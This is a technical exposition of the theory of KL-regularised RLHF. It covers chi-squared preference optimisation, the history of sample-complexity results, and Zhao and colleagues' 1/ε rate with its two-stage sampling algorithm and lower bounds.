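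Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur when the reward is bounded. Rewards are bounded in practice, since a reward model with a limited text length has finitely many inputs and its scores therefore have a maximum. A developer can also clip the scores. But a very high maximum can leave much the same problem, and Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can misrepresent the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large.

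If r̂ lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average learned reward to √(KL/2), so a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats from the reference policy can gain at most about 0.012. Bounding the reward therefore rules out unlimited gains at a tiny KL divergence, but not ordinary overoptimisation, where the KL divergence is several nats.

### Rare, overrated responses with bounded rewards

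*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the KL penalty fails even though all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A safe response has a reference probability of 1/2 and a known reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. All remaining responses have a reward of 0.

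There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The comparisons then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy gives the worthless rare response a probability of 96% and the safe response 4%. Its average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.5 for always giving the safe response.

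In this example, a larger β reduces the loss relative to the safe response, to about 0.03 at β = 0.145. But a larger β also makes the policy less responsive to correct rewards, and Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no β works well.

KL is too weak in such cases because its cost grows only with the logarithm of π/π0. Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence instead, which averages the squared change in this ratio:

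χ²(π‖π0) = ½ · E_{a∼π0}[ ( π(a|x)/π0(a|x) − 1 )² ].

Giving a one-in-a-million response a probability of one half costs 6.2 nats of KL but about 125,000 units of chi-squared divergence.

This divergence also has a direct connection to reward errors. Suppose r̂ has a mean squared error of e² on responses from π0, after removing any constant that comparisons can't determine. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error on responses from another policy π is at most

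e · √( 1 + 2χ²(π‖π0) ).

If r̂ overrates the one-in-a-million response by 1 and is otherwise exact, e is 0.001. For a policy that gives that response half the time, the average error is 0.5, which equals the bound. A chi-squared penalty therefore grows with how wrong a policy's estimated reward could be, which makes it a form of pessimism.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into an algorithm, χPO, by changing one function in DPO. The implicit reward in DPO is β · log(π/π0). In χPO it is

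β · [ π(a|x)/π0(a|x) + log( π(a|x)/π0(a|x) ) ].

The rest of the loss is the same as in DPO, except that χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. The logarithm corresponds to an additional KL penalty. Without this penalty, the best policy could give some responses zero probability, and the step in DPO that recovers the reward from the policy would no longer work.

The new term greatly limits the probability ratio that a high estimated reward can produce. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty allows π/π0 to reach about e^(1/β), which is 485 million at β = 0.05. The combined penalty allows only about 1 + 1/β, or 21, up to a constant factor. In the example with n = 1,000, χPO's target policy at this β gives the safe response a probability of 99.4% and loses only 0.003, even though r̂ has the same error as before.

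The guarantee concerns average true reward with no penalty subtracted. Let C be the average of π/π0 over responses from some comparison policy π, a measure of how well the data cover that policy. With a suitable β, χPO's reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant times

√( C · log N / n ),

where N is the number of policies in the class. A shortfall of ε therefore requires on the order of C · log N / ε² comparisons. The important feature is that only the comparison policy needs good coverage. Ordinary DPO can need data that cover every policy it might choose.

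The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the responses in the data were sampled from π0, that implicit rewards are bounded, and that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The constant in the guarantee grows like e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. The ideal β also depends on C, which a developer doesn't know. Setting β proportional to 1/√n doesn't require knowing C, but it gives a slightly weaker guarantee, with C in place of √C.

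Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapsed at the smaller β and χPO did not. But χPO's penalty is stronger at the same β, and the best results of the two methods differ by less than their standard errors. The experiment shows that χPO degrades less than DPO when β is poorly chosen or training runs too long, but it does not show that χPO beats well-tuned DPO.

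### A preference or a safeguard

The penalty can represent a real preference for text like the reference model's, or it can guard against errors in the learned reward r̂. A developer can tell these roles apart by asking whether the penalty should remain if the reward model were perfect. It should remain in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, because it was part of the task. Ouyang and colleagues used it to limit over-optimisation, and that reason disappears when r̂ equals the true reward r.

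The choice of β also depends on the penalty's role. If the penalty expresses a preference for the reference model's text, β stays fixed as data accumulate, because more comparisons don't change that preference. If it guards against errors in the learned reward, β should shrink as the reward estimate improves, as it does in χPO when β is set proportional to 1/√n.

The theorems about J support the first role, because they count the penalty as part of the goal. They don't show that the Gibbs policy for an incorrect reward has a high true reward, and Kwa et al. and Huang et al. show that it may not. The evidence for reverse KL as a safeguard is mainly empirical, and in Gao et al.'s experiments early stopping worked just as well.

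## Why the objective was used for years without analysis

Researchers knew the formula for the best policy under J long before anyone knew how much feedback was needed to get close to it when the reward is unknown. The missing theorem would give a number of comparisons sufficient to bring the regularised gap below a target ε with high probability, for a given penalty weight β and class of possible reward functions. In December 2023, Xiong and colleagues wrote that a rigorous analysis of the KL-regularised bandit "remains open" and said much the same about DPO and similar algorithms.

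By then, seven years had passed since Jaques and colleagues used the penalty for melodies and four since Ziegler and colleagues used it for language models, but less than two since the InstructGPT paper. Part of the delay may have occurred because few theorists had a reason to study the objective before 2022.

### Policies scored by reward alone

Theorists had studied learning from comparisons for more than a decade. Zhao and colleagues trace the theory of RLHF to work by Yue and colleagues (2012) on duelling bandits, in which a learner picks two actions and sees only which one wins. By 2023, theorists had guarantees for much harder problems. Xiong and colleagues report that Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) showed how to convert algorithms for ordinary rewards into algorithms for comparisons, and that Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave a provably efficient method for learning from a fixed dataset.

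These papers measured a policy by its expected reward, with no penalty. Xiong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both say this directly, so it is the best documented reason for the delay. The policy that maximizes expected reward alone is typically deterministic, so it differs from the Gibbs policy.

A guarantee about reward doesn't imply the same guarantee about the regularised objective, or vice versa. In the example of the dull, decent and excellent bear stories with β = 0.2, always writing the excellent story gives the highest possible reward but falls 0.132 short of the maximum regularised objective. The Gibbs policy maximises the regularised objective, but its average reward is 0.246 below the maximum. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce either gap.

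Scoring by reward alone also limits how fast anyone can learn. If the rewards of two stories differ by 0.1, people prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons before that share is two standard errors above 50%. If the rewards differ by 0.05, it takes about 6,400. A learner that picks the wrong story loses the whole difference, so halving the acceptable loss ε quadruples the number of comparisons, which is the 1/ε² rate.

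Training with a penalty doesn't remove this limit. Ji and colleagues point out that several earlier analyses of KL and entropy penalties remained at 1/ε² because they still measured the final policy by its reward alone.

### A proof step that needed changing

Xiong and colleagues also describe a technical obstacle. Let π̂ be the learned policy, π any policy to compare it with, and Ĵ the regularised value computed with the learned reward r̂. Then

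J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[ r − r̂ ] + E_π̂[ r̂ − r ] + ( Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂) ).

The first two terms are average errors in the learned reward, over responses from π and from π̂. Without a penalty, the last term is the difference between the two policies' estimated rewards. The last term can't be positive then, because the learned policy always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, so a standard proof drops it.

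With a penalty, the learned policy is random, and another policy can have a higher estimated reward. If r̂ is 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 for the three stories, always writing the excellent story gives an estimated reward 0.246 higher than the Gibbs policy does. The proof therefore also has to include the KL terms.

The repair is short. Since π̂ is the Gibbs policy for r̂, the identity for the regularised gap applies with r̂ in place of r, and the last term equals

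−β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π̂(·|x) ) ].

This is never positive, and in the example it is −0.132. Anyone who set out to analyse J could have overcome the obstacle with a few lines of algebra, so it explains little of the delay.

### The penalty as a training aid

Reinforcement-learning theorists did study KL and entropy penalties, mostly to understand their effect on optimisation. Zhao and colleagues describe two examples. Neu and colleagues (2017) showed that many algorithms with entropy penalties are approximate versions of two standard optimisation methods, mirror descent and dual averaging, but left open the statistical case for the penalty. Geist and colleagues (2019) studied how errors in one update carry over to later ones.

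Other researchers proved that a penalty can make training converge faster, but their results concern the number of updates rather than the number of observations, which is what sample complexity measures. Zhao and colleagues note that the sharp convergence results assumed exact or unbiased gradients, or a uniform limit on the error in estimated values. An algorithm that learns from limited feedback generally can't rely on either assumption.

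Many of the best-known algorithms used the previous policy as the reference. Zhao and colleagues give trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and PPO as examples. These algorithms still aim for the highest reward, so theorists studying them had no fixed, penalised optimum to measure a gap from. This probably drew attention away from J, but that is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues don't say that the algorithms caused the delay.

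We can also only infer what part practitioners played. Zhao and colleagues say that reinforcement-learning researchers widely used KL penalties to stabilise training, and Xiong and colleagues complain of ad hoc practices and extensive tuning throughout RLHF. A developer who treats β as a setting, like the learning rate, will try several values and keep the one that produces the best output, and has little reason to ask how many comparisons are needed to maximise J. But not everyone treated β this way, because in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks the penalty was part of the goal.

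### Earlier work on penalised objectives

Some theorists had studied objectives close to J before 2023. Zhao and colleagues cite Langford and Zhang (2007) alongside Xiong and colleagues when they introduce the KL-regularised contextual bandit. In *Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Fontaine, Berthet and Perchet (2018) credit Langford and Zhang with naming contextual bandits, but trace the problem back to Woodroofe (1979). Xiong and colleagues treat Langford and Zhang's bandit as the traditional version and say a major difference is that the best policy under J is random.

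Fontaine and colleagues came much closer to J. They had in mind an online advertiser who doesn't want to stray far from a handcrafted policy that already works. One of their penalties is the reverse KL from such a policy, and their regret includes the penalty. Their objective is essentially J with observed losses in place of human comparisons.

But their method doesn't scale to language models. It divides the possible contexts into bins, learns separately in each, and assumes that similar contexts have similar losses. If the losses are as smooth as their theory allows and one number describes each context, the error falls roughly like T^(−1/3) after T observations, so halving it takes 8 times as many observations. With ten numbers, the error falls roughly like T^(−1/12), and halving it takes about 4,000 times as many. The algorithm also starts by sampling every action in every bin, which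 is impossible when the actions are all possible texts.

Fontaine and colleagues also proved faster rates under favourable conditions. For a fixed set of bins, the error relative to the best policy that is constant within each bin can fall almost like 1/T, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε observations. But the constant in this bound grows with the inverse fourth power of a quantity that is roughly the smallest probability the best policy gives to any action. If that probability is 0.01, the factor is about 100 million.

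Later papers usually credit the first fast rate for a regularised objective to Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*. They studied Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the next state, and began with an agent that receives no reward and tries to make its path as unpredictable as possible. They then added rewards and a bonus of β times the policy's entropy. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes needed is at most of order

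H^8 · S^4 · A / (β · ε),

ignoring logarithmic factors. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so this is a close relative of J.

Tiapkin and colleagues claimed to be the first to obtain a 1/ε rate through regularisation. The claim holds for Markov decision processes, but Fontaine and colleagues had already found fast rates for bandits under more restrictive conditions.

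The 1/ε rate is also an advantage only when ε is small. Without the entropy bonus, the best possible rate is about H³ · S · A / ε². The new bound is lower only if ε is less than β / (H^5 · S^3), again ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states, ten steps and β = 0.1, the gap ε must be below one billionth. The theorem showed that regularisation can change the rate, but the change had no practical benefit.

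The 1/(βε) rate is also consistent with the 1/ε² limit for reward alone. Someone who uses the entropy bonus only to find the policy with the highest reward has to shrink β in proportion to ε, because otherwise the bonus shifts the answer by too much. The factor 1/(βε) then becomes 1/ε².

### An RLHF guarantee two months earlier

Tiapkin's October 2023 follow-up, *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, lowered the bound to H^5 · S² · A / (βε) and replaced the uniform reference with a policy learned from demonstrations. Ji and colleagues quote this bound when they credit Tiapkin and co-authors with the first fast rate.

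These theorems address a different kind of uncertainty from the one in RLHF. Their algorithms estimate how actions change the state, and the exploration bonus in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* allows for errors in those estimates. In RLHF the next state is always known, but the reward has to be learned.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* has a separate result for unknown rewards, based on a simplified version of the InstructGPT pipeline. The algorithm imitates an expert's demonstrations, samples pairs of trajectories from the resulting policy, and fits a reward to people's comparisons of them. It then maximises that reward with a reverse-KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The paper gave a guarantee for KL-regularised RLHF two months before Xiong and colleagues did.

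However, this guarantee is about the final policy's true reward, with no penalty subtracted. The penalty is only a tool, and the theorem sets its weight β in proportion to the number of demonstrations, so that a better imitation policy has more influence. In J, β is part of the goal and stays fixed.

The number of comparisons required is of order ζ · S · A / ε, where ζ depends on how sensitive people's choices are to reward differences. Under Bradley-Terry, ζ is about 5 if total rewards can differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by as much as 5.

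The demonstrations supply the information needed to beat the usual limit and reach a 1/ε rate for reward alone. The expert's average reward must be within ε/15 of the best possible, and the number of demonstrations must also grow like 1/ε. If the expert is deterministic, imitating that many demonstrations already gets within order ε of the best reward, and the paper acknowledges that further training on comparisons wouldn't improve on this. The comparisons help when the expert is random and slightly suboptimal, because imitation alone is then only guaranteed to get within order √ε.

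The theorem requires near-optimal demonstrations, which is a severe restriction for RLHF. Comparisons are attractive partly because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write themselves, and the theorem excludes that case.

The table compares these results with two later ones on the KL-regularised bandit model of RLHF.

| Work | Date | Reference policy | Feedback | Does the score include the penalty? | Growth as ε shrinks |
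|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and colleagues | October 2018 | Any sufficiently smooth known policy | Observed losses | Yes | Usually faster than 1/ε²; near 1/ε in special cases |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | March 2023 | Uniform | Observed state changes | Yes | 1/ε |
| *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, RLHF result | October 2023 | Imitation of an expert | Comparisons and near-optimal demonstrations | No | 1/ε |
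| Xiong and colleagues | December 2023 | Supervised model | Comparisons | Yes | 1/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues | November 2024 | Supervised model | Ratings or comparisons | Yes | 1/ε |

### Another year at the old rate

Even after theorists adopted J as the goal, their results didn't show that the penalty reduced the amount of data needed. Ji and colleagues list the guarantee for Xiong and colleagues' online algorithm as d²/ε², where d is the number of features that determine the reward. Zhao and colleagues name four other papers that modelled RLHF in the same way and obtained almost the same dependence on ε as for bandits without a penalty.

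Zhao and colleagues explain that these papers borrowed their techniques from ordinary bandits. The decomposition of J(π) − J(π̂) shows why such techniques lead to the slower rate. With n comparisons, the average errors in the learned reward typically shrink like 1/√n, so a proof that bounds the first two terms separately and drops the third can only show that the gap shrinks at the same rate. This means order 1/ε² comparisons to reach a gap of ε. The result is correct, but the proof ignores that π̂ also approaches the best policy as r̂ improves.

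Zhao and colleagues proved the faster rate in November 2024. Two of them, Chenlu Ye and Tong Zhang, had also worked on the paper by Xiong and colleagues. The group wrote that it was previously unknown whether regularisation could reduce the samples needed for policy optimisation without additional assumptions. However, Tiapkin and colleagues had claimed a reduction for Markov decision processes in March 2023. Two other members of the group, Heyang Zhao and Quanquan Gu, later joined Ji and colleagues in calling Tiapkin's work pioneering. RLHF theorists may have overlooked it at first because its title and main results were about exploration without rewards.

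## Why the penalty reduces the data needed

With a KL penalty, a small error in the learned reward changes the policy only slightly, and the resulting loss is much smaller than the error. Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) used this to show that reaching a regularised gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε samples, rather than 1/ε², when ε is small enough.

### Two equally good responses

Suppose π0 gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and their true rewards are equal. The best policy also chooses each one half the time. If the learned reward is wrongly higher by δ for the first response, the learned policy π̂ favours that response with odds of e^(δ/β) to 1. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, π̂ chooses the first response 55% of the time. The average true reward stays the same because the responses are equally good, so the only loss is the penalty, which is β times the KL divergence. The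 divergence is 0.005 nats, so the loss is 0.0025.

When the error δ is well below β, the loss is about δ²/(8β), so halving δ from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss to a quarter, about 0.0006.

A learner that maximises reward alone does worse when the estimate reverses the order of two responses. Suppose the second response is better by 0.05 but the learned reward puts the first ahead by 0.05, so the error in the gap is again 0.1. The reward maximiser always gives the first response and loses 0.05. The penalised learner gives the better response 47.5% of the time instead of 52.5%, and its regularised gap is only 0.0025. Halving both the true gap and the error halves the reward maximiser's loss but reduces the penalised learner's regularised gap to a quarter.

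This difference changes how much data the learner needs. After n comparisons between two equally good responses, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of about 2/√n, so the squared error averages 4/n and the expected loss is about 1/(2βn). With β = 0.5, the loss is 0.0025 after 400 comparisons and 0.0006 after 1,600. Halving this loss takes twice as many comparisons, while halving the reward maximiser's worst-case loss takes four times as many.

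The formula δ²/(8β) fails when the error is larger than β. With β = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the split is 99.3/0.7 and the loss is 0.013, although the formula gives 0.063. A policy this lopsided is close to the policy of a reward maximiser. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* also finds that the loss becomes quadratic once the error in the estimated values falls below β. For this pair of responses, the standard error falls to 0.02 only after about 10,000 comparisons.

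### Why the older bound was loose

Write Δ = r̂ − r for the error in the learned reward. The older proofs dropped a KL term from the decomposition of the gap, which leaves

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[ Δ ] − E_π*[ Δ ].

They then replaced both averages with averages of |Δ|. Zhao and colleagues reconstruct the remaining steps. Let C be the largest value that π/π0 takes for any policy and any response. An average over any policy is then at most C times the average over π0, so the gap is at most

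2C · E_π0[ |Δ| ] ≤ 2C · √( E_π0[ Δ² ] ).

With n samples from π0, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n. The bound on the gap shrinks like C/√n, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of C²/ε² samples.

Suppose the errors on the two equally good responses are +0.05 and −0.05. The average absolute error is 0.05 under both policies, so the older argument bounds the gap by 0.1, which is 40 times the actual loss of 0.0025. The signed averages are zero under π* and 0.005 under π̂, so their difference is only twice the actual loss.

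Dropping the KL term therefore loosens the bound only a little. Most of the looseness comes from taking absolute values. Because π* and π̂ are nearly the same policy, their average errors nearly cancel when subtracted, and taking absolute values loses this cancellation. The difference between the averages is the sum of (π̂ − π*) · Δ over all responses. For small errors, π̂ − π* is proportional to Δ/β, so the product is proportional to Δ²/β.

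### The quadratic bound

A short proof turns this into an exact formula. Fix a prompt, and for each t between 0 and 1 let q_t be the Gibbs policy for the reward r + tΔ. Then q_0 is the best policy π* and q_1 is the learned policy π̂. By the identity between the gap and the KL divergence, the regularised gap of q_t is

G(t) = β · KL( q_t ‖ π* ).

The Gibbs formula gives q_t = π* · exp(tΔ/β) / W(t), where W(t) is the average of exp(tΔ/β) under π*. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

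G(t) = t · E_{q_t}[ Δ ] − β · log W(t).

As t increases, the average of Δ under q_t grows at the rate Var_{q_t}(Δ)/β, and β · log W(t) grows at the rate E_{q_t}[Δ]. The derivative of the product t · E_{q_t}[Δ] has two parts, one of which cancels the derivative of the second term. What remains is

G′(t) = t · Var_{q_t}(Δ) / β.

Since G(0) = 0, integrating from 0 to 1 gives the gap of the learned policy:

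J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) · ∫ t · Var_{q_t}(Δ) dt,

averaged over prompts. When the errors are small, all the policies q_t are close to π*, and the gap is about Var_π*(Δ)/(2β). For the two equally good responses, the variance is δ²/4, which gives the δ²/(8β) from before. An error that is the same for every response has zero variance, so it costs nothing.

Zhao and colleagues reach the same derivative and then apply the mean value theorem, by which the gap equals G′(t) for some t between 0 and 1. Because t is at most 1 and a variance is at most the mean square,

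J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_{q_t}[ Δ² ].

This is their main lemma. The version in the body of the paper also states an equality that omits the factor t, although the proof in the appendix includes that factor. For the two responses, the equality without t would give about δ²/(4β), twice the true loss. The inequality is correct either way, and the theorem uses only that.

The average in this bound is over q_t, a policy somewhere between the best one and the learned one. It can't simply be replaced by an average over π0. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and is exactly as good as all the others, but the learned reward overrates it by 1. The mean squared error under π0 is one in a million. Dividing by β = 0.05 gives 0.00002, but the learned policy gives this response a probability of 99.8%, and the actual gap is 0.69. The faster rate therefore needs some guarantee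 that the reward estimate is accurate on the responses that are likely under q_t.

### Sampling in two stages

Zhao and colleagues obtain that guarantee by collecting feedback twice. In the version with direct ratings, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw m prompts, sample a response to each from π0, and collect a rating for each response.
2. Fit a first reward estimate by least squares, choosing the reward function with the smallest total squared difference from the ratings.
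3. Compute the Gibbs policy for this estimate, called the intermediate policy.
4. Draw n more prompts, sample a response to each from the intermediate policy, and collect ratings.
5. Refit the reward on all m + n ratings, and return the Gibbs policy for the new estimate.

When the feedback consists of comparisons, the learner samples two responses to each prompt from the same policy and uses maximum likelihood instead of least squares. Steps 3 and 5 use the planning oracle.

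How much feedback each stage needs depends on coverage, which Zhao and colleagues measure with D². Any two possible reward functions have a squared difference on a single prompt and response, and an average squared difference over prompts from d0 and responses from π0. D² is the largest possible ratio of the first to the second. If the fitted reward has a mean squared error of e² on samples from π0, its error on any response that π0 can produce is at most D · e.

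When the reward is a linear function of d features, D² can be as low as order d if π0 samples the features evenly. When each response's reward can vary independently, D² is at least the inverse of the smallest probability that π0 gives to any response. For text, that inverse is enormous.

Let B be the largest possible reward and N the number of candidate reward functions (for an infinite class, the number needed to approximate all of them). The sample sizes are of order

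m = D² · B² · log N / β²  and  n = B² · log N / (β · ε),

where the logarithm also includes the permitted probability of failure.

The first stage estimates every reward only to within β. After m ratings, the mean squared error under π0 is of order B² · log N / m, and the squared error on any one response is at most D² times that. Setting this bound equal to β² gives the formula for m, which doesn't involve the target ε.

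The first and final estimates are both within β of the truth, so the reward behind q_t differs from the first estimate by at most 2β. The Gibbs weights exp(r/β) therefore differ by a factor of at most e². Rescaling them to sum to one can contribute another factor of e², so q_t gives each response at most e⁴, or about 55, times its probability under the intermediate policy.

This factor of 55 doesn't depend on D. The quadratic bound therefore holds, up to a constant, with the average taken over the intermediate policy, which supplied the second batch of responses. The mean squared error on such responses is of order B² · log N / n, so dividing by β and setting the result equal to ε gives the formula for n.

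Coverage affects only m, so it adds to the number of ratings needed for accuracy instead of multiplying it. If all the ratings came from π0, the same reasoning would give a requirement of D² · B² · log N / (βε) ratings. The table compares the two requirements for β = 0.1, D² = 1,000 and B = 1, leaving out constants and log N.

| Target gap ε | First stage | Second stage | Two-stage total | All samples from π0 |
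|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000,000 |

The second stage needs more feedback than the first only when ε is below β/D², which is 0.0001 here. For larger ε, the first stage uses nearly all the feedback to make its estimate roughly right everywhere, and the total hardly depends on ε.

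The omitted constants are large. The proof uses a factor of 128 in the first stage, so m is 128 million ratings when β = 0.1, D² = 1,000 and the logarithm is 10. By comparison, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The theorem shows how the number of ratings needed grows, but developers can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

Two rounds of labelling are practical. Zhao and colleagues point out that collecting human feedback while a model is still changing is expensive, and their algorithm needs only one intermediate model. They say earlier methods that combined a fixed dataset with online sampling could need as many online rounds as there are possible actions.

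Coverage is the doubtful assumption. In Huang and colleagues' example, the learner cannot tell two rare responses apart after n = 1,000 comparisons, and D² is about 1,000. With β = 0.05, the first stage would then need about 400,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. That is hundreds of times more data than the learner has, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, call the coverage assumption relatively strong and incompatible with practical RLHF. They include all four researchers behind the two-stage result. Their online algorithm does not need the assumption, and *Towards a Sharp Analysis* weakens it for learning from a fixed dataset.

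Zhao and colleagues tested mixed sampling on synthetic data, with five possible responses and a uniform reference policy. Taking half the samples from the intermediate policy gave a much smaller gap than taking all of them from π0. The penalty weight also markedly affected the gap. Because each response had a reference probability of 20%, the experiment didn't test the case in which a good response is rare.

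### A limit on any algorithm

A cleverer algorithm couldn't improve on the 1/ε rate in general. For ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, Zhao and colleagues prove that every algorithm has some problem on which it needs at least on the order of

min{ log N / (β · ε), log N / ε² }

samples. The same limit holds for ratings and for comparisons.

The proof uses M equally common prompts, each with two responses. One response has an average reward of 1/2 + c and the other 1/2, and the learner must find the better one for every prompt. There are 2^M possible reward functions, so log N is proportional to M. With T ratings, each prompt gets about T/M, and telling its two responses apart takes on the order of 1/c² ratings.

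With an even reference policy, a learner that can't tell them apart does best to give each response half the time. This costs

β · log cosh( c/(2β) ),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The cost is about c²/(8β) when c is much smaller than β, and about c/2 when c is much larger. The hardest problem for a given ε is the one where this cost is about ε. If ε is well below β, that means a c of order √(βε), and the learner needs on the order of M/(βε) ratings. Otherwise it means a c of order ε, and the learner needs M/ε².

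The first term in the minimum is the smaller one when ε is below β, so the penalty reduces the requirement by a factor of β/ε. These are the two terms without log N or constants:

| β | ε | Without the saving, 1/ε² | With it, 1/(βε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

With InstructGPT's penalty weight of β = 0.02 and a target gap of ε = 0.01, the penalty reduces the data needed by only a factor of two. Bringing the learned policy within 0.01 nats of the best one at that weight requires a gap of ε = 0.0002, which makes 1/(βε) equal to 250,000.

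*Sharp Sample Complexity* finds the same two regimes in decision problems with several steps, where the learner knows the rewards but must estimate how actions change the state. Its lower bound uses the same log cosh expression. In simulations with two actions, the loss fell first as 1/√N and then as 1/N, where N is the number of samples per state-action pair. The loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted formula for N between 100 and 30 million. This is good evidence that, at least in very small problems, the transition is gradual and occurs at realistic sample sizes.

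A very strong penalty removes the need for data. The reference policy π0 is the Gibbs policy for a reward estimate that is the same for every response, so the exact formula for the gap applies to it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the error is at most 1/4, and the gap of π0 is at most 1/(8β). With β = 10, π0 is within 0.0125 of the maximum without any further training. *Sharp Sample Complexity* proves a similar bound for problems with several steps.

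The lower bound by Zhao and colleagues uses only two responses per prompt, so it doesn't show how the number of samples needed grows with the number of responses. Suppose there is one prompt with K responses, all equally likely and equally good. If each gets n/K ratings, the squared errors in the estimated rewards are of order K/n, and the regularised gap is of order K/(βn). Ji and colleagues prove that this dependence on K is unavoidable when the responses' rewards are unrelated, since some problems then need on the order of K/(βε) samples.

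### The cost of using comparisons

When people compare responses instead of rating them, the factor B² in both sample sizes becomes e^B. The new factor is about 2.7 when rewards range from 0 to 1, 148 when they range from 0 to 5, and 22,000 when they range from 0 to 10.

The sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model causes this growth. People choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6. Telling these gaps apart takes far more comparisons than telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, where the share rises from 50% to 73%. A comparison gives about 38 times as much statistical information about the gap when the true gap is 0 as when it is 5.

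A developer can't avoid the factor by rescaling the rewards, since the Bradley-Terry model fixes their units. Zhao and colleagues note that such a factor is common in the theory of RLHF. The factor is a worst case, and a learner may do much better if the responses it compares are usually close in quality.

### What the rate means for reward

The 1/ε rate applies to the regularised gap, which includes the penalty, so it doesn't mean that a developer can find the highest-reward response with on the order of 1/ε samples. With β = 0.2, the Gibbs policy for the dull, decent and excellent bear stories averages 0.246 less reward per prompt than the highest-reward response. Over 1,000 such prompts, this would add 246 to its ordinary regret without adding anything to its regularised regret. Ji and colleagues remark more generally that an algorithm with very low regularised regret might not have the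 lowest possible ordinary regret.

Someone who cares only about reward can still use the penalty by making β small, and a short derivation shows how small. Let the best response to a prompt have reward r_max and probability p under π0. The policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from π0, so its regularised value is r_max − β · log(1/p). The Gibbs policy π* maximises the regularised value, so J(π*) is at least r_max − β · log(1/p).

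Now suppose the learned policy π̂ has a regularised gap of at most ε/2. Its average reward is at least J(π̂), because the penalty is never negative. Putting these steps together,

E_π̂[ r ] ≥ J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − ε/2 ≥ r_max − β · log(1/p) − ε/2.

The reward is within ε of the maximum if β · log(1/p) is also at most ε/2, which means β = ε / (2 · log(1/p)). Putting this β and a gap of ε/2 into the 1/(βε) rate gives

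4 · log(1/p) / ε².

The data needed again grows as 1/ε², now multiplied by log(1/p), where p is the probability of the best response. For the excellent story, with p = 0.05, log(1/p) is 3.0. For a text of 100 tokens that each have probability 0.3, it is about 120, and getting within 0.1 of the best reward would require a β of about 0.0004, one fiftieth of InstructGPT's value.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* makes the same comparison for a uniform reference policy. With A actions, p is 1/A, so the reward shortfall is at most β · log A per step. *Sharp Sample Complexity* also concludes that using the penalty only to approximate the unpenalised optimum brings the number of samples needed back to order 1/ε².

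A larger β than the one in the derivation is sometimes enough. In the story example with β = 0.05, the bound allows the Gibbs policy to fall 0.15 short of the best reward, but it falls only about 0.0007 short because the excellent story is much better than the others. The bound is close to the actual shortfall when the difference in reward is small. If there are two responses and the better one's reward is only 2ε higher, the Gibbs policy comes within ε of the best reward only if it gives the better response at least half the time. This requires β to be at most 2ε / log((1 − p)/p), which for a rare response is about four times the value in the derivation.

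The penalty therefore reduces the data needed if staying close to π0 is part of the goal. If the penalty is only a safeguard against reward errors, getting within ε of the highest true reward still takes on the order of 1/ε² samples in the worst case.

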